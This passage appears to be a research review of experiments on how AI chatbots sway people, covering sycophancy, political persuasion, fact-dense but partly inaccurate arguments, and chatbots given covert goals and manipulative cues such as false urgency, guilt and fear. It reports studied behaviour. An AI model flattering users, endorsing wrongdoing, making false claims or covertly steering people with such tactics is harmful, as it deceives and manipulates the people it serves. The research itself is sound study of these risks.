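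In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to evaluate medical answers from doctors and from an LLM. People found even the inaccurate LLM answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. This shows that laypeople often cannot spot bad medical advice, but not why they missed the errors, because the answers differed in both wording and substance.

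UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. In the experiment, 70 people read either original reviews or LLM summaries of them, for products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. The reported 32% is the difference in percentage points and understates the relative increase, which is about 62%.

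The researchers picked reviews whose tone the LLM had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. Someone who reads that a bad headset is good should want it more, even without a cognitive bias. LLMs changed the sentiment of only 26.5% of all the reviews the researchers tested, so the average effect on shoppers is presumably much smaller.

Users who test a chatbot for themselves may not learn much about its reliability. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study of 254 people who had 551 open-ended conversations with AI. Many tried trick questions and took the chatbot to be reliable if it passed. But trust also rose among people who found a problem. They tended to look for glaring faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for a crime, and could miss subtler ones, such as an implicit social bias.

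The researchers attribute the rising trust partly to a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations. This is plausible, but the account describes no experiment that varied any of these. A chatbot that gives useful answers for half an hour would probably earn some trust even if it wrote badly.

### Warmth without flattery

Warmth is easier to isolate, because a researcher can make an answer friendlier without changing its argument. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a flood-barrier project in a fictional city so that none of their 407 participants in the United Kingdom would already have an opinion about it. Participants read that experts wanted to set aside a budget for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4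 and answered both questions again.

The assistant gave every participant the same pre-written arguments against the experts. It was warm to half of them, with greetings, praise and emojis, and neutral to the other half. Separately, the researchers varied whether it explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which they call contextualisation.

The neutral assistant without contextualisation was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points. With both, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than the neutral assistant's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may look like an attempt to persuade, and that references to someone's hobbies may seem odd from an otherwise impersonal assistant, but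 they did not test either explanation.

These estimates are uncertain because the sample could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than those observed, and barely significant results from such a study often shrink when it is repeated. Contextualised answers were also about 21 words longer, and once the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor contextualisation had a significant effect on its own. The experiment is too weak to show that warmth puts people off, but it gives no support to the idea that friendliness makes the same argument more convincing.

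In this experiment, neither cue detectably changed trust, and the researchers found no sign that either influenced confidence through trust. Many theories assume, by contrast, that a friendly manner wins trust, which then changes minds. People who thought the assistant was competent did move further from the experts. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, so people may have thought better of the assistant because it had already persuaded them.

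The assistant's style made no detectable difference to the decision on the budget. Of the people who had first approved it, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the group. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. No group read the same counterarguments without a chatbot, so these results may not show that people deferred to a machine over experts. The counterarguments might have persuaded as many people in a leaflet.

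Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also found that warmth mattered little. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI reply about it. The reply either took their side or disapproved of what they had done, and it was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Taking their side had a large effect, but the style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

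In a companion experiment with 801 people, the researchers kept the neutral replies but told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but the label also had no significant effect on how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Theories of social treatment and the machine heuristic predict that such a label should weaken or strengthen a message, but this experiment found neither effect. Measuring only trust can therefore be misleading, because people can trust an adviser less and still follow the advice just as much.

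### Flattery and agreement

Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy to include approving of what the user has done, as well as agreeing with false claims. They tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

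On a scale from 1 to 7, people who imagined a dispute felt 2.04 points more in the right after a sycophantic reply than after a disapproving one in the first experiment, and 1.53 points more in the second. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and the difference was 1.04 points. Willingness to repair the relationship was also lower after sycophantic replies, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes but only 0.49 in the real ones. The effects may have been smaller in real conflicts because people know more about their own quarrels than a short story tells them, and have firmer views about who started them.

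Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for advice. They also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with three-quarters of the others.

The comparison group in these experiments received disapproving replies from an AI, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

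Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used a control group to separate the effects of agreement and challenge. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, some with one that questioned it, and some with one that had no special instructions. The control group chatted about cats and dogs. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, a change of similar size. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

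These are small shifts after a short conversation. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later experiment by the same team that gives better evidence of the cause. It involved 1,183 people and three models, and it tested agreeable and disagreeable chatbots both with and without facts. The agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. The one-sided facts therefore account for most of the effect on political opinions, though the compliments may bring people back to the chatbot.

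*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a number puzzle to show that selected facts can mislead even someone who has no confirmation bias. A hidden rule produces sets of three numbers. A user who has seen 2-4-6 suspects that the rule is "even numbers that rise by two", but the real rule is "even numbers". The user mentions this guess to a sycophantic assistant, which offers a set that fits it, 8-10-12. If the user takes this set for a fair sample of what the rule produces, they will reasonably become more confident in the wrong rule.

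An invented example shows how fast this happens. Suppose the real rule allows 100 equally likely sets, 10 of which fit the user's rule of rising by two. The set 8-10-12 then has a probability of 1 in 10 under the user's rule and 1 in 100 under the real one, so it multiplies the odds for the user's rule by 10. After a second example that fits the user's rule, the odds are 100 times what they were at the start. An assistant that picked at random from the 100 sets would refute the user's idea with its first example nine times out of ten.

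Batista and Griffiths also prove what happens on average across many such users. Let $h$ be a possible rule, $d_0$ the original evidence and $d_1$ the assistant's example. If users propose each rule as often as the original evidence makes it probable, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The left side is the average belief in a rule after the conversation, and the right side is the belief before it. The two are equal, so the group learns nothing, but each user becomes surer of the idea they proposed. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* cites related models in which this false confidence grows even when users know the chatbot may be sycophantic.

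The experiment used the same puzzle with 557 people and GPT-5.1, over three rounds. When the assistant drew its examples from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% did with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, about the same as the 8.4% who succeeded when the assistant was instructed to confirm their guesses. The default assistant also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic ones did. When the assistant was instructed to praise people's thinking but not told which examples to choose, 11.8% found the rule, so praise evidently did no more harm than the default choice of examples.

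One result fits the theory less well. An assistant that deliberately contradicted people's guesses helped only 14.1% of them, not significantly more than one that confirmed the guesses, so simply disagreeing with users is less useful than giving them a representative sample. A set such as 2-8-14 refutes "rises by two" but also suggests "rises by six", and three rounds may be too few to get from one wrong idea to the right one.

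Users can also select the evidence they see through the questions they ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a contested subject, such as universal health care or student debt. Some used an ordinary search box, some a chatbot running on GPT-4, and some a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 articles. On average, the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with the search box, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave links.

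People put more of their opinions into a chat message than into a search box. One chatbot user asked whether it would be better to look at "greedy" college pricing than to keep debating loan forgiveness. Afterwards, everyone read one article from each side. Chatbot users leaned towards agreeing with the article that matched their views about twice as strongly as search users did. But after about 20 minutes, their attitudes to the subject had not changed significantly more than those of search users, and their essays were no more one-sided.

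Sharma and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to use chatbots that secretly leaned towards or against their views. The bias in people's questions reached 43% with the chatbot that agreed with them, against 16% with a neutral one and 12% with one that opposed them. The neutral figure comes from participants in the first study, so people were randomly assigned only between the two slanted chatbots, whose results also differ the most. The opposing chatbot did little to make people's questions more balanced, though their essays became somewhat less one-sided.

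Users of the opposing chatbot noticed its slant, but users of the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more slanted than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. Rathje and colleagues also found that people described agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A survey that asks users whether their chatbot is biased may therefore mostly measure whether the chatbot disagrees with them.

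## Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change opinions

Most of the opinion shifts in the experiments above were small, and they came from chatbots that agreed with people or chose which facts to show them. Chatbots that argue for a political position can shift opinions much further. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested this with 19 models, 707 political statements and 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. The paper's larger figure of 76,977 participants includes repeat counts of people who joined more than one of its three studies.

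Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked with a model that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9.4 points compared with a control group. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people probably change their view of a single policy more readily than their vote.

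Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. A message from GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation raised it by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and the conversation by another 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their experiments were smaller and could more easily miss a difference of this size. A seven-turn conversation also contains far more material than a 200-word message, so the extra arguments may explain the difference, rather than the exchange itself.

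Models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. At each turn, a model generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of two freely available models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore does not need the largest models or permission from the companies that run them.

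### Matching the argument to the person

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the common fear that AI will learn about each voter and choose the argument most likely to work on that person. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and never more than 1 point under any method. In the simplest method, the model saw how the person had rated the statement and the reasons they had given. In others, the researchers trained the chatbot, or the model that picked its replies, on conversations accompanied by details such as age, party and ideology.

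A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated online with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of higher agreement with the opponent after the debate were 81% greater than with a human who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans.

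The 81% is a change in odds, and it comes from comparing GPT-4, which had the personal details, with a human who did not. It therefore combines the benefit of the details with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same kinds of chatbot with and without personal information, in a sample large enough to detect an effect of half a point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

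Personalising a political argument therefore seems to make it slightly more persuasive. Personal details may matter more in a phishing email, where they also make the sender look genuine.

### Facts against psychological tactics

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. Several resemble the techniques of salespeople and canvassers. Under the "norms" strategy, which uses social proof, the model emphasised that other people agreed with the statement. In "deep canvassing", it drew out and listened to the person's views before arguing. It connected the statement to the person's values in "moral reframing" and used personal experiences and narrative in "storytelling". Under the "information" strategy, the model was told to provide plenty of facts and evidence. One group of models was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

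The information strategy worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction that gave the model no strategy. The next-best strategy beat the bare instruction by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the bare instruction.

This tests how well language models carry out these tactics, and they may be bad at some of them. A chatbot has no personal experiences to draw on. The consent form had also told participants that they might be talking to an AI, and people may not feel that a machine has really listened to them. But in a later experiment, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they had based on information.

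The advantage of using facts varies more in experiments on real elections. In the study that Vargiu and Nai discuss, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opponents of the candidate the chatbot supported moved by about 10 points. The effects also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, on which people probably had less settled opinions than on Trump.

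*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) analysed 27 strategies in the American conversations and found that factual information was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion. A referee objected in the peer review file that this evidence was only correlational. For example, a chatbot may offer more facts to people who ask interested questions, and those people may be easier to persuade anyway.

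In Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly barred some chatbots from using facts. The supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on voting intentions. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after conversations with a chatbot that supported him and could use facts, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot could not use them. Barring facts made no significant difference to the effect of the chatbot that supported the Liberal leader Mark Carney, and in Poland the strategies did not differ significantly in their effect on voting intentions. Facts evidently help more in some contests than in others, and a chatbot can shift voting intentions without them.

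### Claim density

To find out why the information strategy worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They call this number information density, but it counts claims whether or not they are true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information strategy and fewer than 10 with the other strategies.

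Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but the 95% interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies to compare. Across all combinations of model, training and strategy, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness.

Random assignment shows that the information strategy caused people to change their minds more, but the number of claims may not be the reason. A model instructed to use evidence may also choose better arguments or sound more serious. A stronger test would limit how much a model can say while keeping its instructions the same.

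Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three experiments on attitudes, people discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a human or one of several recent models. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 previous conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

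| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers calculated the last lead using the AI's result in that experiment alone, and the others using its average across all three. No individual human outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

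Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

The researchers then limited the AI's replies to about the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

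People also rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human than before. If warmth or rapport had been the main source of its advantage, those ratings should have fallen most.

But the restriction made the AI write less, take longer to answer and make fewer claims, and any of these changes might have made it less persuasive. In an analysis that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which supports claim density as the explanation but doesn't prove it.

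The debaters' results do not fit the theory perfectly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, and if that was an increase of 54%, they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their statistical model, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Debaters may choose better claims, or persuade in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

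### When the claims are false

In the 2025 programme, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed fairly closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information strategy, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and strategy would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

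False claims may be a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has used up its best evidence may start to invent some. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information and found that it was no more persuasive than usual. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that when the total number of claims was the same, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive.

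The election experiments are consistent with that. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Yet the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters less than the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters. The two groups of voters differ in other ways, but one would not expect this result if inaccurate claims made a chatbot much more persuasive.

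In the experiments with human and AI persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

These findings are puzzling for research on biases. People seem to have responded to reasons, since facts persuaded them more than social proof, storytelling or attention to their values, but false reasons worked about as well as true ones. A plausible explanation from vigilance theory is that few people know enough to tell whether a figure about hospital waiting times is right, and nobody can look up 37 claims during a 14-minute chat. If most claims from such a source are true, it is sensible to believe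 an unfamiliar one, even though this will sometimes be a mistake.

People might still be biased in how much they conclude from the claims. Someone who argues for one side leaves out the facts that favour the other, so a long list of favourable facts is weaker evidence than the same list from a neutral source. The number puzzle showed how selected examples can make people surer of a wrong idea, and a persuasive chatbot selects its examples to persuade. These experiments did not test whether people allow for this selection.

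People do sometimes discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, even though it was arguing for the view most academic economists hold.

Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

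In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. Falsehood may therefore matter more in promoting conspiracy theories than in arguing about policy, because a chatbot can find plenty of facts for or against a tax but few that suggest the moon landing was faked.

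### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect of claim density. Each claim may add some weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students did. Only the last is clearly a heuristic, and their data cannot distinguish it from the other two.

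The second explanation predicts that extra claims will gradually stop helping. If each claim has a probability $q$ of being the one that convinces someone, the probability that at least one of $n$ claims does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With an invented $q$ of 0.1, five claims would convince 41% of people, 12 would convince 72% and 37 would convince 98%, so later claims add less than earlier ones. The real results also flattened out, as going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier programme, where conversations usually contained fewer claims. But the other explanations can produce the same pattern if a chatbot uses its best arguments first, or if 37 arguments do not look much more impressive than 12.

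The weak effect of personalisation counts somewhat against the second explanation. If everyone had a different decisive argument, a chatbot given information about the person should have found it sooner. But age, party and a short written explanation may reveal too little about what would convince someone.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by independently varying the number of claims, their content and their fit with the listener. Some weeks beforehand, participants would rank what matters most to them about several policies, such as cost, safety or fairness. Researchers would prepare true claims about each concern and check with a separate group that the claims were about equally convincing on average. A chatbot would then use one of five scripts, all with the same delays between messages. Researchers would add neutral description of the policy to the shorter scripts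 so that everyone read the same number of words.

| Script | If each claim adds weight | If one claim must fit the person | If number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random claims | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect |
| Three claims about the person's main concern | Small effect | Large effect | Small effect |
| Twelve different claims | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Three random claims, reworded to look like twelve | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |
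| Three random claims, openly repeated | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect |

The last script is necessary because rewording a claim also repeats it, and repetition alone could make the claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). If disguised repetition persuaded people more than open repetition, the likely reason would be that it seemed to contain more claims. Half of the participants should also discuss a policy that would affect them personally, since the number of claims should influence them less if people use that number as a cue.

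The experiment would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is to have $n \approx 16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for people's initial opinions, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,600 people per script, or 8,000 in all. That is well within the range of the studies already described. If more than one explanation is partly right, the sizes of the differences would show how much each contributes.

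### Actions and lasting effects

People may agree with a chatbot without acting on it. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Human canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

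Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, but people also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were for helping people plan their donation and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. The second technique relies on commitment bias, which salespeople also use. The ratings do not show that this technique worked, or even that Claude used it, because people who have just decided to give may rate everything their partner did favourably.

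Filling a conversation with information seems to be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to support political causes, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address. The effects on attitudes and actions were not correlated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. Researchers who measure only opinions could therefore misjudge which technique works best for a fraudster or a campaign that needs people to act.

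The effects on opinion fade but can last for months. After one month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 programme, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American election experiment. The later programme followed people for five to ten months, most of them for about ten. Among the 2,782 who answered again, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

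An effect that remains after ten months is unlikely to come only from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The follow-up is also evidence, though only weak evidence, against the idea that number is a cue. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if people had merely been impressed by the length of the AI's case, the AI's effect should have shrunk more than that of the human persuaders. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. The evidence is weak because both remaining effects are small and uncertain, and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

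### People paid to listen

Participants in the later programme received about £12 an hour, and the attitude conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers excluded people who failed an engagement check. Participants in the 2025 programme could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many evidently found the conversation interesting. However, they had already chosen to take part in a study, whereas someone who gets an unexpected political message can ignore it.

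This affects persuasion with facts more than most other methods, because people have to read the facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that long, information-dense conversations may be the hardest kind to bring about outside a survey. They cite *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate in an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 participants. It found no distinguishable difference between the two, and a video is much easier to show to people who have not asked for it.

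Nobody in these experiments argued for the other side, either. In an election, a voter who hears a chatbot's case for one candidate will probably also meet adverts, news reports and relatives who favour the other. However, participants in the election experiments changed their minds even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

The number of people who listen can matter more than how far each one moves. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points, but only one voter in 200 talks to it for long enough. The average opinion among all voters then moves by 0.05 points. An advert that moved every voter by 0.1 points would have twice that effect.

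## Experiments in which an assistant hides its aim

In most of those persuasion experiments, people could tell that their partner was arguing for one side. Someone who asks an assistant which fund to buy, or accepts its help with a difficult email, has less reason to expect persuasion. If people discount advice from a source with an obvious motive, a system that hides its motive should be more persuasive. People may also keep trusting it as an expert (authority bias) or as an objective machine (the machine heuristic).

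### A covert goal with and without pressure tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, reports a test with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each person rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then discussed it for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with secret instructions to steer them towards one answer. The rest turned over six cards with short arguments or reviews that also favoured one answer.

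The researchers gave one version of the chatbot only the covert goal, and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. They told another version to pursue its goal with manipulative cues. They looked for eight such cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, false promises, maligning another group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them.

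An AI model that labelled the policy conversations found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot instructed to use cues, and in 8.8% of responses from the chatbot given only a goal. If the cues were spread randomly across responses, about 84% of five-response conversations with the first chatbot would contain at least one, compared with 37% for the second. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that used cues often with one that still used some.

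The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many people changed their views. People "switched" if they crossed from the opposing side to the one the chatbot or cards favoured. They "hardened" if they began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Slanted cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot with a covert goal and cues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
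| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards, but the cue-heavy chatbot was not significantly more effective than the other. For switching, the difference between the two chatbots has a rough 95% interval of about −3 to 10 percentage points, so the tactics may still have helped a little.

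They seem to have helped more in the other two subjects. In finance, the cue-heavy chatbot hardened the preferences of significantly more people but did not persuade significantly more to switch. In health, it hardened more people's preferences and persuaded more people to switch, while the chatbot with only a goal hardened fewer preferences than the cards did.

The cues may not be the reason. The researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear how often they appeared elsewhere. People also found the health chatbot with only a goal more repetitive than the cue-heavy one and rated its knowledge lower, at 2.78 out of 5 compared with 3.32. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model stay close to the information they had supplied. The instruction to use cues may have helped mainly by making the chatbot livelier. The ban on deception may also have limited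 the chatbot that had only a goal.

The health cards were unusually persuasive too. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, the finance cards as analysts' opinions, and the policy cards as summaries of search results. Social proof could explain the difference, but so could the fact that people know less about an invented supplement than about a public policy.

Some people also acted on what they had heard. In finance, 52% of people who read the cards staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% of those who talked to the chatbot given only a goal and 62% of those who talked to the cue-heavy one. More people agreed to sign a petition after a policy conversation, but donations did not rise significantly. In health, neither chatbot made people more likely to pay for a trial of the supplement or ask to see an adviser.

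The researchers also checked whether individual cues correlated with success. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act in line with its aim. Beliefs changed more often when the chatbot maligned another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings, such as the news media.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Fear and guilt may put people off, but a model may also use them when someone is already resisting. The labels are also uncertain, because the model that assigned them was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. To find out whether fear works, researchers would have to assign it at random, separately from guilt and the other cues.

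Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indians hardened their views less often but were more willing to sign up for something or give money. These differences do not show that AI manipulates people more successfully in one country than in another, because the comparisons pooled results from the cards and both chatbots. Indian participants may also be more willing to act in a study regardless of who makes the case, and they considered different policies and funds.

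### Steering people towards a bad choice

Unlike the Google DeepMind experiments, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included an honest assistant. Its 233 participants imagined either shopping, for example for a fitness tracker, or dealing with a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation came with four options. For the tracker, one suited the shopper's needs and budget, one looked like a scam, one was overpriced and had needless features, and one looked cheap but required a subscription that would eventually break the budget. The harmful options for personal problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

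People rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the assistant was meant to help. A manipulative version earned points for steering people towards a particular harmful option. A third version had the same incentive and also had a list of established psychological tactics.

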